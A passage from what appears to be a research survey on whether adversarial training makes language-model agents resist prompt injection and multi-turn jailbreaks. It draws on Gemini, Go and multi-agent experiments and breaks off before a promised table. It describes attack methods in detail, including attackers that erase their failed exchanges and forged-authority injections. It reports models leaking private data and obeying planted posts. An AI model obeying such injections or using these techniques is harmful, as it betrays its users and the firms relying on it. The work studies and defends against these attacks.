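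Self-play can also worsen a model's answers to harmless requests, even when the model rarely refuses them. With self-play alone, Qwen2.5-14B rarely over-refused, but its win rate against GPT-4o in a test of general answers fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. The game's reward did not measure the quality of harmless answers. Liu and colleagues fixed this by also training the model on good answers it had written before self-play began, which raised the win rate to 38.1%. This added training made the model less resistant to WildJailbreak's attacks, which succeeded 37.2% of the time with it and 27.2% without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.4% even with the added training.

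AdvGame did better at preserving general ability. Its Qwen model kept the same score on a broad test of knowledge, and both of its models improved on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult requests. Training also made the models more resistant to attacks that adapted to them. PAIR, which rewrites a jailbreak after each failure, succeeded on 45.0% of HarmBench's harmful requests against the original Qwen model and on 7.2% after training. The success rate of GCG, which searches for strings that are often unreadable, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. AdvGame trains only on readable attacks, so the smaller gain against GCG is unsurprising.

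### Gemini after the attacker adapted

Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 shows how much a test with old attacks can overstate the benefit of this training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team first wrote varied conversations in which an agent used tools such as email, then generated thousands of injections that made the agent leak private data. To get good training responses, the team added a warning against revealing private information and kept the answers that ignored the injection and did what the user wanted. It trained Gemini on these answers and also used adversarial training through reinforcement learning.

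Shi and colleagues first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The tests used five tools that were absent from the adversarial training. The attacks succeeded on 92% of the prompts against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The researchers say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there.

Three attack methods then optimised their injections against Gemini 2.5 itself. Each tried to make the agent send out a user's passport number, either through the email tool, which was included in the training, or through the calendar tool, which was not. The table shows the share of test cases in which each attack succeeded against Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5.

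| Attack method | Email, included in training | Calendar, left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, which writes ordinary language | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, which writes ordinary language | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which adds random-looking text | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Attack success fell by 47 percentage points on average, but the resistance transferred unevenly. Training cut Actor-Critic's success rate by about 38% for both tools, so resistance to that attack transferred fully to the calendar. Training cut TAP's success rate by almost half for email but hardly at all for the calendar. Although both attacks generate ordinary language, resistance to one on a new tool poorly predicted resistance to the other.

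Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, and they think Gemini 2.5's greater capability contributed to the smaller gains against attacks in ordinary language. Adversarial training did not noticeably reduce Gemini 2.5's usefulness, and the model matched other leading models in a public ranking based on users' preferences.

In the worst case, adding a warning to the prompt protected the model more than adversarial training did. When the team put a warning after the retrieved text telling the adversarially trained model not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate with the calendar fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training. But such a rule is awkward for an agent whose user sometimes wants it to share private information, such as a purchasing agent that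 has to give a supplier the firm's delivery address.

### Newer models and attackers that converse

OpenAI continued GPT-Red's approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In OpenAI's automated tests, resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, counted per query to the defender, and resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. In Gray Swan's test, which allowed 15 attempts per scenario, attackers' estimated success rate was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's test can therefore still measure substantial improvement, whereas OpenAI's scores are already close to 100%. OpenAI has also begun to separate training from testing more carefully. Half of the prompts in GPT-6 Astra's fixed-jailbreak tests came from an attacker that wrote none of the training data.

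Anthropic's models have improved too. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In a coding test with 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the report. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. The model is far safer if 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded.

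Resistance to jailbreaks can also weaken between versions. After it regressed in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI uses attackers that probe GPT-6 Astra, read its answers and change their strategy over several turns. These attackers differ considerably from those used in training, and the model resisted them better than its predecessors did, so the resistance it gained in training carried over to some extent. But the attackers act as users seeking harmful help, and the model can refuse them without failing a legitimate task. A supplier's agent has a different aim, and the purchasing agent has to keep talking to it to do its task.

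Self-RedTeam's results suggest that attacks carried out over a conversation are harder to defend against than single messages. Its training used single messages. This training cut the success rate of PAIR, which also tries one message at a time, by 39% to 51% across three sizes of Qwen model. It cut the success rate of X-Teaming, in which another model plans and conducts a conversation, by only 9% to 30%, and X-Teaming still succeeded in 62% to 80% of cases.

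In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task finds a simulated message board where posts from other agents urge it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The posts are written in advance, and nobody replies to the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had failed on only one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct injections, followed the posted instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never followed them. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke failures, so 52% is not an estimate of everyday behaviour, but the result does show that GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect resistance to direct injections did not extend to the posts. The direct evidence on training with generated attacks shows large gains against inserted instructions and only partial transfer to new tasks and tools.

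## Whether resisting the strongest attacker implies resisting every other agent

There is a good argument for expecting more transfer than these tests found. GPT-Red practises on its target and often gets feedback on how close each failed attack came. A purchasing agent that resists such an attacker should have little trouble with a supplier's agent that has never dealt with it.

### The worst-case argument

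Let L(d, a) be the probability that defender d fails against sender a, and let M be a set of possible senders. Let W(d) be the highest failure probability that any sender in M can cause. Suppose the training attacker a comes within e of this worst case. Then for every sender b in M:

L(d, b) ≤ W(d), because no sender in M does better than W(d)

W(d) ≤ L(d, a) + e, because the attacker is within e of the worst case

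Therefore L(d, b) ≤ L(d, a) + e.

For example, if the purchasing agent fails 2% of the time against the training attacker and e is one percentage point, no sender in M, even one that nobody has tested, can make it fail more than 3% of the time.

Nobody can measure e directly. If someone finds a sender in M that succeeds 40% of the time, e must be at least 38 points. If nobody finds one, e may be small or the search may have been poor. The value of e also depends on the defender, which changes with training, so an attacker that was close to the worst case before an update may be far from it afterwards. The argument holds only if the attacker is strong against the released model.

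### Applying the premises to the purchasing agent

The argument works only if the hostile agent's behaviour is in M. GPT-Red mostly inserts one text into the defender's work, whereas the supplier's agent talks for twenty turns and tells the truth for eleven of them. Resisting every one-message attack does not imply resisting every conversation, although the converse is true because a single message is a one-turn conversation. A developer could widen M to include all conversations, but the attacker would then have far more to search and would probably end up further from the worst case.

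The attacker must also be close to the worst case. In the office chair example, it would need to have found a message almost as effective as the best one any supplier could send to this buyer. This requirement is demanding, and most of the available evidence concerns it.

Training and deployment must count the same things as failure. If H(d, b) is the probability of an outcome the firm would regard as a failure, the bound protects the firm only if H(d, b) ≤ L(d, b), which holds when training also counts every such outcome. In training, the purchasing agent fails if it sends out bank details or makes an unauthorised payment. When it pays $230 a chair because of a false claim about a rival, it does neither, so L is zero for that conversation. The bound is still correct, but it doesn't limit the $8,000 the firm has lost. Training can also count outcomes that users wouldn't. In one example from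 Wallace and colleagues, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese, which the grading code counted as a violation although few users would call it a failure.

If the developer counts a bad bargain as a failure, the bound becomes useless. Suppose the purchasing agent fails whenever it pays too much or comes back without chairs. The worst possible supplier refuses to sell at a fair price, so every defender fails against it and W(d) is 100%, a bound that allows any failure rate.

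*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) demonstrates this problem in simple games where both players can gain. An adversary rewarded only for lowering its partner's score learned to sabotage the game by collecting no coins, so every partner scored zero. The paper instead trained adversaries that had to play sensibly for some partner. In a cooking game, one of these exposed a real weakness in its partner, which assumed that the two cooks would always pass each other clockwise. A supplier is more like this second adversary, since it earns nothing by wrecking the sale. A better measure of the purchasing agent's failure might therefore be how much worse it did than a competent buyer would have done with the same supplier.

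Finally, the defender must be in the same situation in training and deployment. An agent that learned to ignore instructions in an inbox may later have a payment tool, a memory of earlier dealings and a supplier whose messages arrive in the user role. Gemini 2.5 resisted attacks unevenly through email and the calendar, which showed how much a change of tool can matter. Averages can hide such differences. An agent with a 2% failure rate across all tasks could be failing every time on 2% of them, and a hostile agent that found those tasks would concentrate on them.

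### Why there may be room to spare

A proponent of this kind of training can reply that the bound is much more pessimistic than necessary. Most peer agents are far weaker than the worst-case attacker. They have fewer queries than the training attacker, they see only the defender's replies, and nobody has trained them to attack. Even if e is large, the purchasing agent may rarely meet a sender that could exploit the gap.

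Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, provide some support for the idea that a model that resists the strongest attacker will resist other agents. They tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models with jailbreaks that imitate human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A strong purchasing agent would therefore have a considerable advantage over a supplier's cheap, less capable bot.

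The same result is less comforting when the supplier uses the stronger model, which will often happen because both firms can buy from the same few companies. Attack success also correlated with the attacker's score on the social-science parts of a broad knowledge test. This suggests, but does not prove, that attack skill comes partly from general knowledge about people, which a peer agent may have without any attack training.

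A peer with few queries and little access is less able to discover an attack, but it can still copy one that somebody else found. The reply holds best for a supplier's agent that improvises, and less well for one whose owner has practised on the same model or bought a working method from someone who has.

### How far attackers were from the worst case

Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each of 12 published defences to see how much stronger an attacker could be than those the defences' developers had used in testing. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks came from gradient-based search (which uses the network's internal calculations to improve an attack), reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

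In the model-driven search, one model proposed new versions of promising attacks, and another scored the results from 1 to 10 to guide the next round. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the paper describing the defence and revised each attack over five rounds.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attacks |
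|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 tested) | Marks trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds protective wording | 95% or more |
| Training (3 tested) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (4 tested) | Has a separate model look for attacks | About 90% or more for three, 71% for the other |
| Secret knowledge (2 tested) | Uses a hidden check to detect whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour | 95% for one; over 80% accuracy in making the other do the attacker's task |

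The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. For agent tasks, each rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one query succeeded. The rates also depend on the underlying model. When the defence marked off trusted text, the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 99% of scenarios but against GPT-5 Mini in 47%.

MetaSecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injections, shows how large the gap can be. Its developers reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The search raised this to 96%, so for an M that includes both kinds of attack, e was at least 94 points for the fixed set. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, it took a median of 37 queries to get its first success. A supplier's agent would not get the scores that guided this search, but it could plausibly send 37 messages.

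Even the search fell well short of the worst case. In 29 scenarios that both the search and people attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

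The human results also partly support the reply that most senders are weak. In one challenge, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini when the defence repeated the user's request. A randomly chosen attacker would almost certainly have failed, but the group as a whole broke every defence. A released model may face a similarly large group, so it is only somewhat reassuring that the typical attacker is weak.

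These experiments do not refute the worst-case argument for GPT-Red, because the defences that relied on training had mostly used fixed or weak attacks. Nasr and colleagues expect training to work better when the attacker keeps optimising against the defender. They add that, in earlier work on image recognition, even this kind of training protected a model only against the types of attack used in training.

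Results published since then are mixed. *SecPO* (2026) describes a defence that combines adversarial training on strong attacks with a new training objective. Its version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, had an attack success rate of 8.8% under the strongest published adaptive attack, compared with 78.8% for MetaSecAlign. The highest rate from any of three such attacks was 13.3%, compared with 94.0%. This large improvement shows that the failures Nasr and colleagues found were not inevitable.

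*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the results of adding a trained attacker's attacks to a defender's training data. The defender became more resistant to similar attacks, but not to strategies left out of the data. The paper attributes this to the attacker's narrowing to one method, so an attacker used for training has to use a range of strategies as well as succeed.

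It is unclear why the two defences fared so differently, since the models and training methods also differed. An experiment by Paulus and colleagues suggests that the choice of M matters. Their trained defender failed on 11.3% of harmful requests against the attacker it had trained with. PAIR and TAP, which also write readable text, succeeded slightly less often, so the training attacker was the strongest of the readable ones tested. The worst-case argument therefore holds here if M contains only readable attacks. If M also includes GCG's often unreadable strings, which succeeded on 25.3% of requests, e is at least 14 points.

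An attacker can also look weak because it never succeeded in training and so learned nothing. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) addresses this by training one attacker against a sequence of increasingly resistant models. This attacker succeeded against leading models and defences, and its skill carried over to models and tests it had not trained on. A developer whose attacker scores zero should check whether the attacker ever learned to attack.

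### Adversaries in simulated sports and Go

Competitive games are a cleaner test of whether a training opponent is near the worst case. The other premises hold almost automatically, because every opponent can make the same legal moves, failure means losing, and the defender plays the same game throughout. If a defender beats its training opponents and then loses to a new one, its training opponents were probably not close to the worst case.

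In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The researchers trained a new blocker against a frozen copy of the runner, using less than 3% as many training steps as the runner had. The new blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the new blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games, so the blocker had been winning by confusing the runner. Hiding a normal blocker's position made that blocker much harder to beat.

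After further training against this blocker, the runner lost to it only about 10% of the time, down from 87%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new blockers against the improved runner. The new blockers won at least as often as the original had, but by a different method, tripping the runner while lying down. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play normal opponents, and one trained against both kinds still did somewhat worse against normal opponents than before.

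These robots were not especially capable, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) also found exploitable weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The first adversary got KataGo to end games too early. A fixed rule against early passing stopped this completely, but a second adversary soon beat the patched program. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture.

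KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of later versions of this defence and of a more thorough one, with nine rounds in which an adversary found an attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The table gives the adversaries' win rates.

| Defender | Old adversary, before the defence | Old adversary, after the defence | Newly trained or retrained adversary |
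|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid runner, trained against the blocker | 87% | About 10% | As high as before or higher |
| KataGo with a rule against early passing | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 97% | 0% | 47% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 97% | 0% | 92% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 97% | Low single digits | 81% |

The number of search steps KataGo used per move differs between some of these figures, so the columns show the pattern better than the exact size of each change. For example, the old adversary's 0% in May 2023 came from 50 games with 32 search steps per move, and the retrained adversary's 47% came from 400 games with 4,096 steps per move.

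The nine-round experiment most closely resembles self-play between an attacker and a defender. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but the next adversary in the series won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. The earlier adversaries' win rates were therefore more than 30 percentage points below the worst case. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 search steps per move, after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. All the adversaries still used rings of stones, with variations that looked minor to human players.

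Changing the network did not solve the problem either. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a mixed design that includes a transformer and lowered the estimated probability of a successful ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%, but they measured this on 24 recorded games from the original adversary. The Go experiments give little reason to expect the improvement to hold against an adversary that adapts.

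### What carries over to language

The Go adversary that beat KataGo loses to human amateurs. An agent can be poor at attacking in general and still have one method that works on a particular defender. This counts against the reply that most peers are weaker than the training attacker, because that reply depends on strength being a single ranking. GPT-Red's attacks transfer unevenly between defenders, which suggests that language models also have individual weaknesses.

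Copying also worked in Go. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack from records of the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert did this without help from a program, the adversary's computing power, or its access to KataGo's network. The adversary was less effective against other programs when it was not adapted to them, winning 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against another.

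Some features of Go should make defence easier for a Go program than for a language model. The opponent has a limited number of legal moves, everyone agrees on who won, and the program gives up nothing useful by resisting its opponent. A language model acting as a purchasing agent faces an almost unlimited range of messages and can also fail by refusing a good deal.

Other differences favour language models. The Go adversaries could run the defender's network on any position, which a peer agent usually cannot do with a commercial model. KataGo's training included very few attacks, and even the nine-round version practised against one adversary at a time, and those adversaries all used the same basic trick. GPT-Red trains against many defenders on many kinds of task. A language model may also be able to learn a general principle, such as ignoring orders from senders without authority, that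 covers many differently worded attacks. GPT-5.6's gains on held-out attacks suggest it learned something like this, though far from perfectly.

The defences in Go also made attacks more expensive. The adversary that won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. A supplier hoping to save a few thousand dollars might not pay for a long search for a successful attack, even if one exists. Training can therefore be worthwhile even if it falls far short of a worst-case guarantee, but its value then depends on how much an attack costs and how much the attacker could gain.

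The rule against early passing shows that a fixed restriction can eliminate one kind of failure whatever the opponent tries. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test that repeatedly rewrites injections to get past a defence, also found that the most robust agent systems were ones that use restrictions. These were CaMeL and ROPE, which limit where the details of an agent's action may come from. A developer can instead train a detector on the test's attacks, but the test can then search for new attacks that get past it. The purchasing agent's firm could require that bank account numbers come only from its own records. That would stop a supplier from redirecting a payment by email, but it would not help with the price, which has to come from the supplier.

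## Repeated attempts, memory and long conversations

A supplier's agent that cannot redirect a payment can still keep arguing about the price, or open a new conversation and use what it learned in the last one. Researchers call most such attacks "multi-turn", but the term covers four things that affect the purchasing agent differently.

| What is added | In the office-chair example | Who should benefit |
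|---|---|---|
| More attempts | The supplier's agent opens fifty separate conversations | The attacker |
| An attacker that remembers | It notes which claims the buyer doubted and avoids them next time | The attacker |
| A defender that remembers | The buyer recalls the claims it has already caught out | Usually the defender |
| A conversation that builds on itself | Eleven honest turns make the lie at the twelfth more believable | The attacker, if the earlier turns matter |

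Experiments often change several of these at once. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn jailbreaks, points out that one method may beat another because it writes better messages, changes direction at better times, or gets more tries. *M2S* (2025) cites work in which people attacking over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench's requests, while automated single-message attacks had single-digit success rates against strong defences. Because one set of attacks was written by people and the other was automated, the gap does not measure the effect of extra turns alone.

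### What repetition does by itself

GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^n, would be about 5% after 100 attempts, 39% after 1,000 and 92% after 5,000. One supplier is unlikely to open 1,000 conversations about office chairs, but a widely used model could easily encounter 1,000 hostile senders.

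An attacker that learns does better than this. If its chance of success starts at 0.05% per attempt and rises by 0.05 percentage points after every 100 attempts, it has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, even though no single attempt has more than a 0.5% chance.

The formula also assumes that every scenario is equally hard, which can make it overstate the risk. Suppose 0.05% is an average over 100 scenarios, 99 of which are impossible to attack while the last has a 5% failure rate. An attacker that makes 1,000 attempts at each scenario will almost certainly succeed only in the last one, so it beats 1% of scenarios, while the formula predicts 39%. However, an attacker that finds the weak scenario needs only about 20 attempts on average to succeed there.

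*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows the second effect. Its attacker beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on 24.4% of HarmBench's requests with one run per request. For five independent runs, the formula predicts 75%, but the attacker succeeded on 42.2%. Some requests were evidently much harder than others, and further runs mostly repeated the earlier results. Converting a failure rate per attempt into a risk over many attempts therefore requires knowing how the failures are distributed and whether the attacker learns.

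### What an attacker gains by remembering

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests attackers that learn from their failures. It uses 21 scenarios, each with a task for the defender, some text that the attacker controls, and a rule for when the attacker wins, which code can check. In one scenario, the defender rates vendors and the attacker writes part of one vendor's questionnaire. The attacker wins if that vendor gets a security score of at least 70.

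A "battle" gives the attacker up to 15 attempts at one scenario. After each attempt, the attacker receives the defender's reply and feedback from the checking code. It keeps all its earlier attempts in memory, while the defender starts each attempt with no memory of the previous ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including itself, in five battles per scenario against each model, for a total of 945 battles.

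On the first attempt, the attackers never beat Opus or GPT-5.4, and they beat Gemini in 1.0% of battles. Within 15 attempts, they beat Opus in 7.9% of battles, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini in 16.8%. The next table combines the three defenders and adds the formula's predictions from the first attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Battles won, out of 945 | Share won | Share predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
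| 3 | 35 | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 48 | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 85 | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 108 | 11.4% | 4.7% |

The attackers won more than twice as often as predicted, but the prediction is based on only three first-attempt wins. The true first-attempt rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, and the formula would then predict about 13% after 15 attempts. The table alone therefore does not establish that the attackers learned.

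The attackers won about 1.7% of the remaining battles on each of the second and third attempts, roughly five times the rate on the first. The rate then fell below 1%. Attackers may learn most from their first look at the defender's replies, and the later slowdown would be expected if attackers beat the weak scenarios early. The scenarios were unequal, with 30 of the 108 wins coming from one in which the defender drafts replies to support tickets, and none coming from six others.

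A separate experiment gives better evidence of learning because it kept the number of attempts fixed. Jain and colleagues tested attackers on three scenarios, with and without access to their earlier attempts and the defender's replies, and allowed 15 attempts per battle in both cases. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none of 36.

Even in such a small sample, that difference is hard to put down to chance. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 against none would still be a large difference. Memory seems to have helped the better attacker most. Opus won 11 of its 18 battles with a history, and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18. The attackers with a history also got feedback from the checking code, which a supplier's agent would not have, though it would at least know whether it got its price.

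### Weaknesses that differ between defenders

Persistent attackers mostly exposed faults specific to each model. Jain and colleagues reran the scenarios with the largest differences, using Opus as the attacker and 60 battles per defender. In one scenario, the defender had to keep a previous user's password secret. Opus lost 38 battles, GPT-5.4 lost 14 and Gemini lost 12. In another, the defender had to reject a weak conference paper even though the author's rebuttal contained forged review scores. Opus lost none, GPT-5.4 lost one and Gemini lost 47. Averaging these two scenarios would make Opus and Gemini look more alike than they are.

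The successful attacks were hard to reuse, especially against other models. Jain and colleagues took the attackers' messages from 62 successful battles and replayed each sequence unchanged three times against each of the three models. The replays succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model that had originally lost and in 11.8% against the other two. Luck also played a large part, since about a third of the replays failed against a model that the same messages had already beaten.

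How well attack sequences transferred between models depended heavily on the direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Sequences that had beaten Opus, which lost the fewest battles overall, beat Gemini in 3 of 36. In the human competition described earlier, by contrast, attacks that worked on the most resistant model often worked on the rest.

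Because the faults were specific, a targeted instruction could fix some of them. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions telling it, in effect, to trust a task's main text over later additions that contradict it. They ran 540 battles on six scenarios, half of them with the paragraph, and the attackers' success rate was 40.7% without it and 25.9% with it.

| Scenario | Battles lost without the paragraph, out of 45 | Battles lost with it, out of 45 |
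|---|---|---|
| Forged review scores | 13 | 0 |
| False claim of authority over a game merchant | 10 | 0 |
| Vendor's security questionnaire | 6 | 1 |
| Instructions inside a meeting transcript | 30 | 23 |
| Approval of vulnerable code | 33 | 28 |
| Previous user's password | 18 | 18 |

The paragraph eliminated the attacker's wins that depended on false authority, but it did not help protect the password, which the attacker obtained without contradicting anything. The changes in the middle three rows are small enough to be due to chance. In a small check on ordinary requests, helpfulness did not drop: 22 of 30 answers were rated helpful without the paragraph and 23 of 30 with it.

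A purchasing agent that followed the same rule might catch the supplier's lie, because the claim that the rival now charges $260 contradicts the rival's own quote of $190. But prices change during a negotiation, and the agent would also disregard a true report of an increase, and perhaps a better offer from the supplier itself.

### When the defender remembers too

Long contact can also help the defender. Jain and colleagues ran another 216 battles in which Opus attacked the three models in three scenarios. The defender's memory was cleared after each attempt in half of the battles and kept the whole exchange in the rest. The researchers also varied whether the attacker's instructions said to expect a new session every time or a continuing dialogue.

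| Attacker's instructions | Defender forgets | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Written for separate sessions | 57.4% of battles won | 31.5% |
| Written for a continuing dialogue | 3.7% | 14.8% |

When the defender kept earlier attempts in memory, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% with the attacker's instructions unchanged. It was 14.8% when the instructions were also suited to a continuing dialogue. Failed attempts probably make the next one easier to recognise, because the fifth version of a request looks much more suspicious to a defender that has seen the first four.

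This result deserves weight because it runs against the usual assumption that more contact favours the attacker, but it is less general than the averages suggest. In the top row, defenders lost 14 fewer battles with memory, and 12 of those were in the scenario with the meeting transcript. In the password scenario, losses fell only from 13 of 18 to 11, and in the scenario with forged review scores, defenders lost 5 of 18 with or without memory.

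The drop to 14.8% is also hard to attribute to the defenders' memory. The dialogue instructions made Opus a much worse attacker even against defenders that forgot everything, perhaps because the instructions described a situation Opus was not in. Under those instructions, defenders with memory lost more battles than those without (8 of 54, compared with 2), although a difference of that size could be due to chance. An attacker trained to hold a conversation might do considerably better than Opus, which was following a prompt.

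The benefit of memory may not be fixed either, since training on whole conversations could teach a defender to use an opponent's earlier failures as evidence.

Developers' choices about the software around a model, including its memory, matter a great deal. In a competition that Jain and colleagues organised, teams wrote their own software for attackers and defenders, all using the small open model gpt-oss-20b. The attackers' success rate ranged from 5.7% against the most resistant defender to 32.2% against the least resistant. The more resistant defenders were not noticeably less helpful with ordinary requests, although the helpfulness tests used different scenarios and sometimes different versions of the software.

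None of the defenders in the main experiments could use real tools, and most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario had only five battles. The checks also counted some outputs that did no obvious harm, such as a forbidden referral code in a reply to the attacker who supplied it. Comparisons within an experiment are therefore more useful than the absolute rates, which are weak evidence of how often a working agent would make a bad payment.

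### Attackers that erase their failures

An attacker can get around the defender's memory if it controls the record of the conversation. The customer's software usually sends a commercial language model the whole conversation again with each new message. A customer can therefore delete an exchange that went badly, and the model will have no trace of it.

Novikova and colleagues built their attacker, R³, around this possibility. After each reply, a judge model scores how much harmful content the target has revealed, from 0 to 100. If the score is not higher than the best so far, R³ deletes the exchange from the target's conversation, records why the attempt failed in a running summary, and tries something else. Each run allows 20 messages, including the deleted ones.

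The researchers removed parts of this design in turn to find out which mattered. The table shows the share of harmful tasks on which at least one of five runs succeeded, averaged over two pairings of target and test.

| Version of the attacker | Target still sees failed exchanges | Attacker keeps the reasons for failure | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete R³ | No | Yes, in a summary | 51.1% |
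| Judge's explanations in place of the summary | No | Yes | 48.3% |
| Deletion without memory | No | No | 36.1% |
| No deletion | Yes | Yes, in a summary | 35.6% |

Deleting failed attempts helped only when the attacker remembered them, and remembering them helped much less when the target could see them too. The last row fits the finding by Jain and colleagues that a defender can benefit from its memory. It is also closest to a live negotiation, where a supplier's agent cannot delete its messages from the buyer's records. But if the buyer starts each session with no memory of the last, the supplier's agent can get much the same advantage by starting a new session.

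Novikova and colleagues suggest that companies keep their own records of refused exchanges, so that a customer cannot erase them. Their targets included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, which are all old models now, and a single judge model both assigned the scores and decided which attempts succeeded. These limitations should affect the comparison between versions less than the success rates.

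### Planning or retrying

R³'s conversations look less planned than one might expect. It deleted about half of its exchanges. Only 15% to 21% of deletions led directly to a message that it kept, and it used up all the retries allowed in 68% to 94% of its longer conversations. Novikova and colleagues describe the method as "limited rejection sampling with memory", which means trying many messages, discarding the failures and remembering why they failed.

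The judge's scores did not show steady progress either. On HarmBench, a conversation became two to five times more likely to succeed later once its score left the lowest fifth of the scale, but further increases added little. Conversations that reached the top fifth without succeeding went on to succeed only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that peaked in the middle fifth. R³'s own rule is part of the reason, because almost no new message can beat a very high score.

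Yang and colleagues argued in 2025 that repeated sampling might explain most multi-turn jailbreaks. Novikova and colleagues counter that R³ did better than earlier methods with the same number of messages. On HarmBench, one run of R³ beat five runs of every rival against three of the six targets. Against GPT-4o, for example, one run succeeded on 24.4% of requests, while the best rival reached 15.6% in five. The results of the versions in the table also differed by up to 15 percentage points, despite equal budgets.

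These comparisons are good evidence that R³ does more than draw again from the same distribution. They support the claim that it learns from failures, but they do not show that the attacker plans several turns ahead.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much of a successful multi-turn attack is needed to reproduce its result. They removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages that gets as far as the original attack. If a five-turn attack still works with its last two messages but not with the last one alone, its effective horizon is 2 and its ratio of horizon to original length is 2/5, or 0.4.

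Wei and colleagues applied this test to X-Teaming, which plans its conversations, and to TROJail, which is trained with reinforcement learning. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked again with only the last message. For longer attacks, an average of 50% to 60% of the messages were enough. A larger test of X-Teaming on 1,500 harmful requests produced 111 successful five-turn attacks, for which an average of 51% of the messages were enough.

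The true ratio may be somewhat higher. The researchers looked for the shortest ending that worked, and a target's replies vary between runs, so a short ending could occasionally succeed by luck. Wei and colleagues note that repeated replays would give a more reliable estimate.

Unnecessary history could also hinder the attacker. In a second experiment, attacks that had failed after five turns got up to five more. They continued from the whole conversation, from its best point with all earlier messages, or from that same point with only the messages needed to reach it. The table shows the average percentage-point gain in success rate across six targets.

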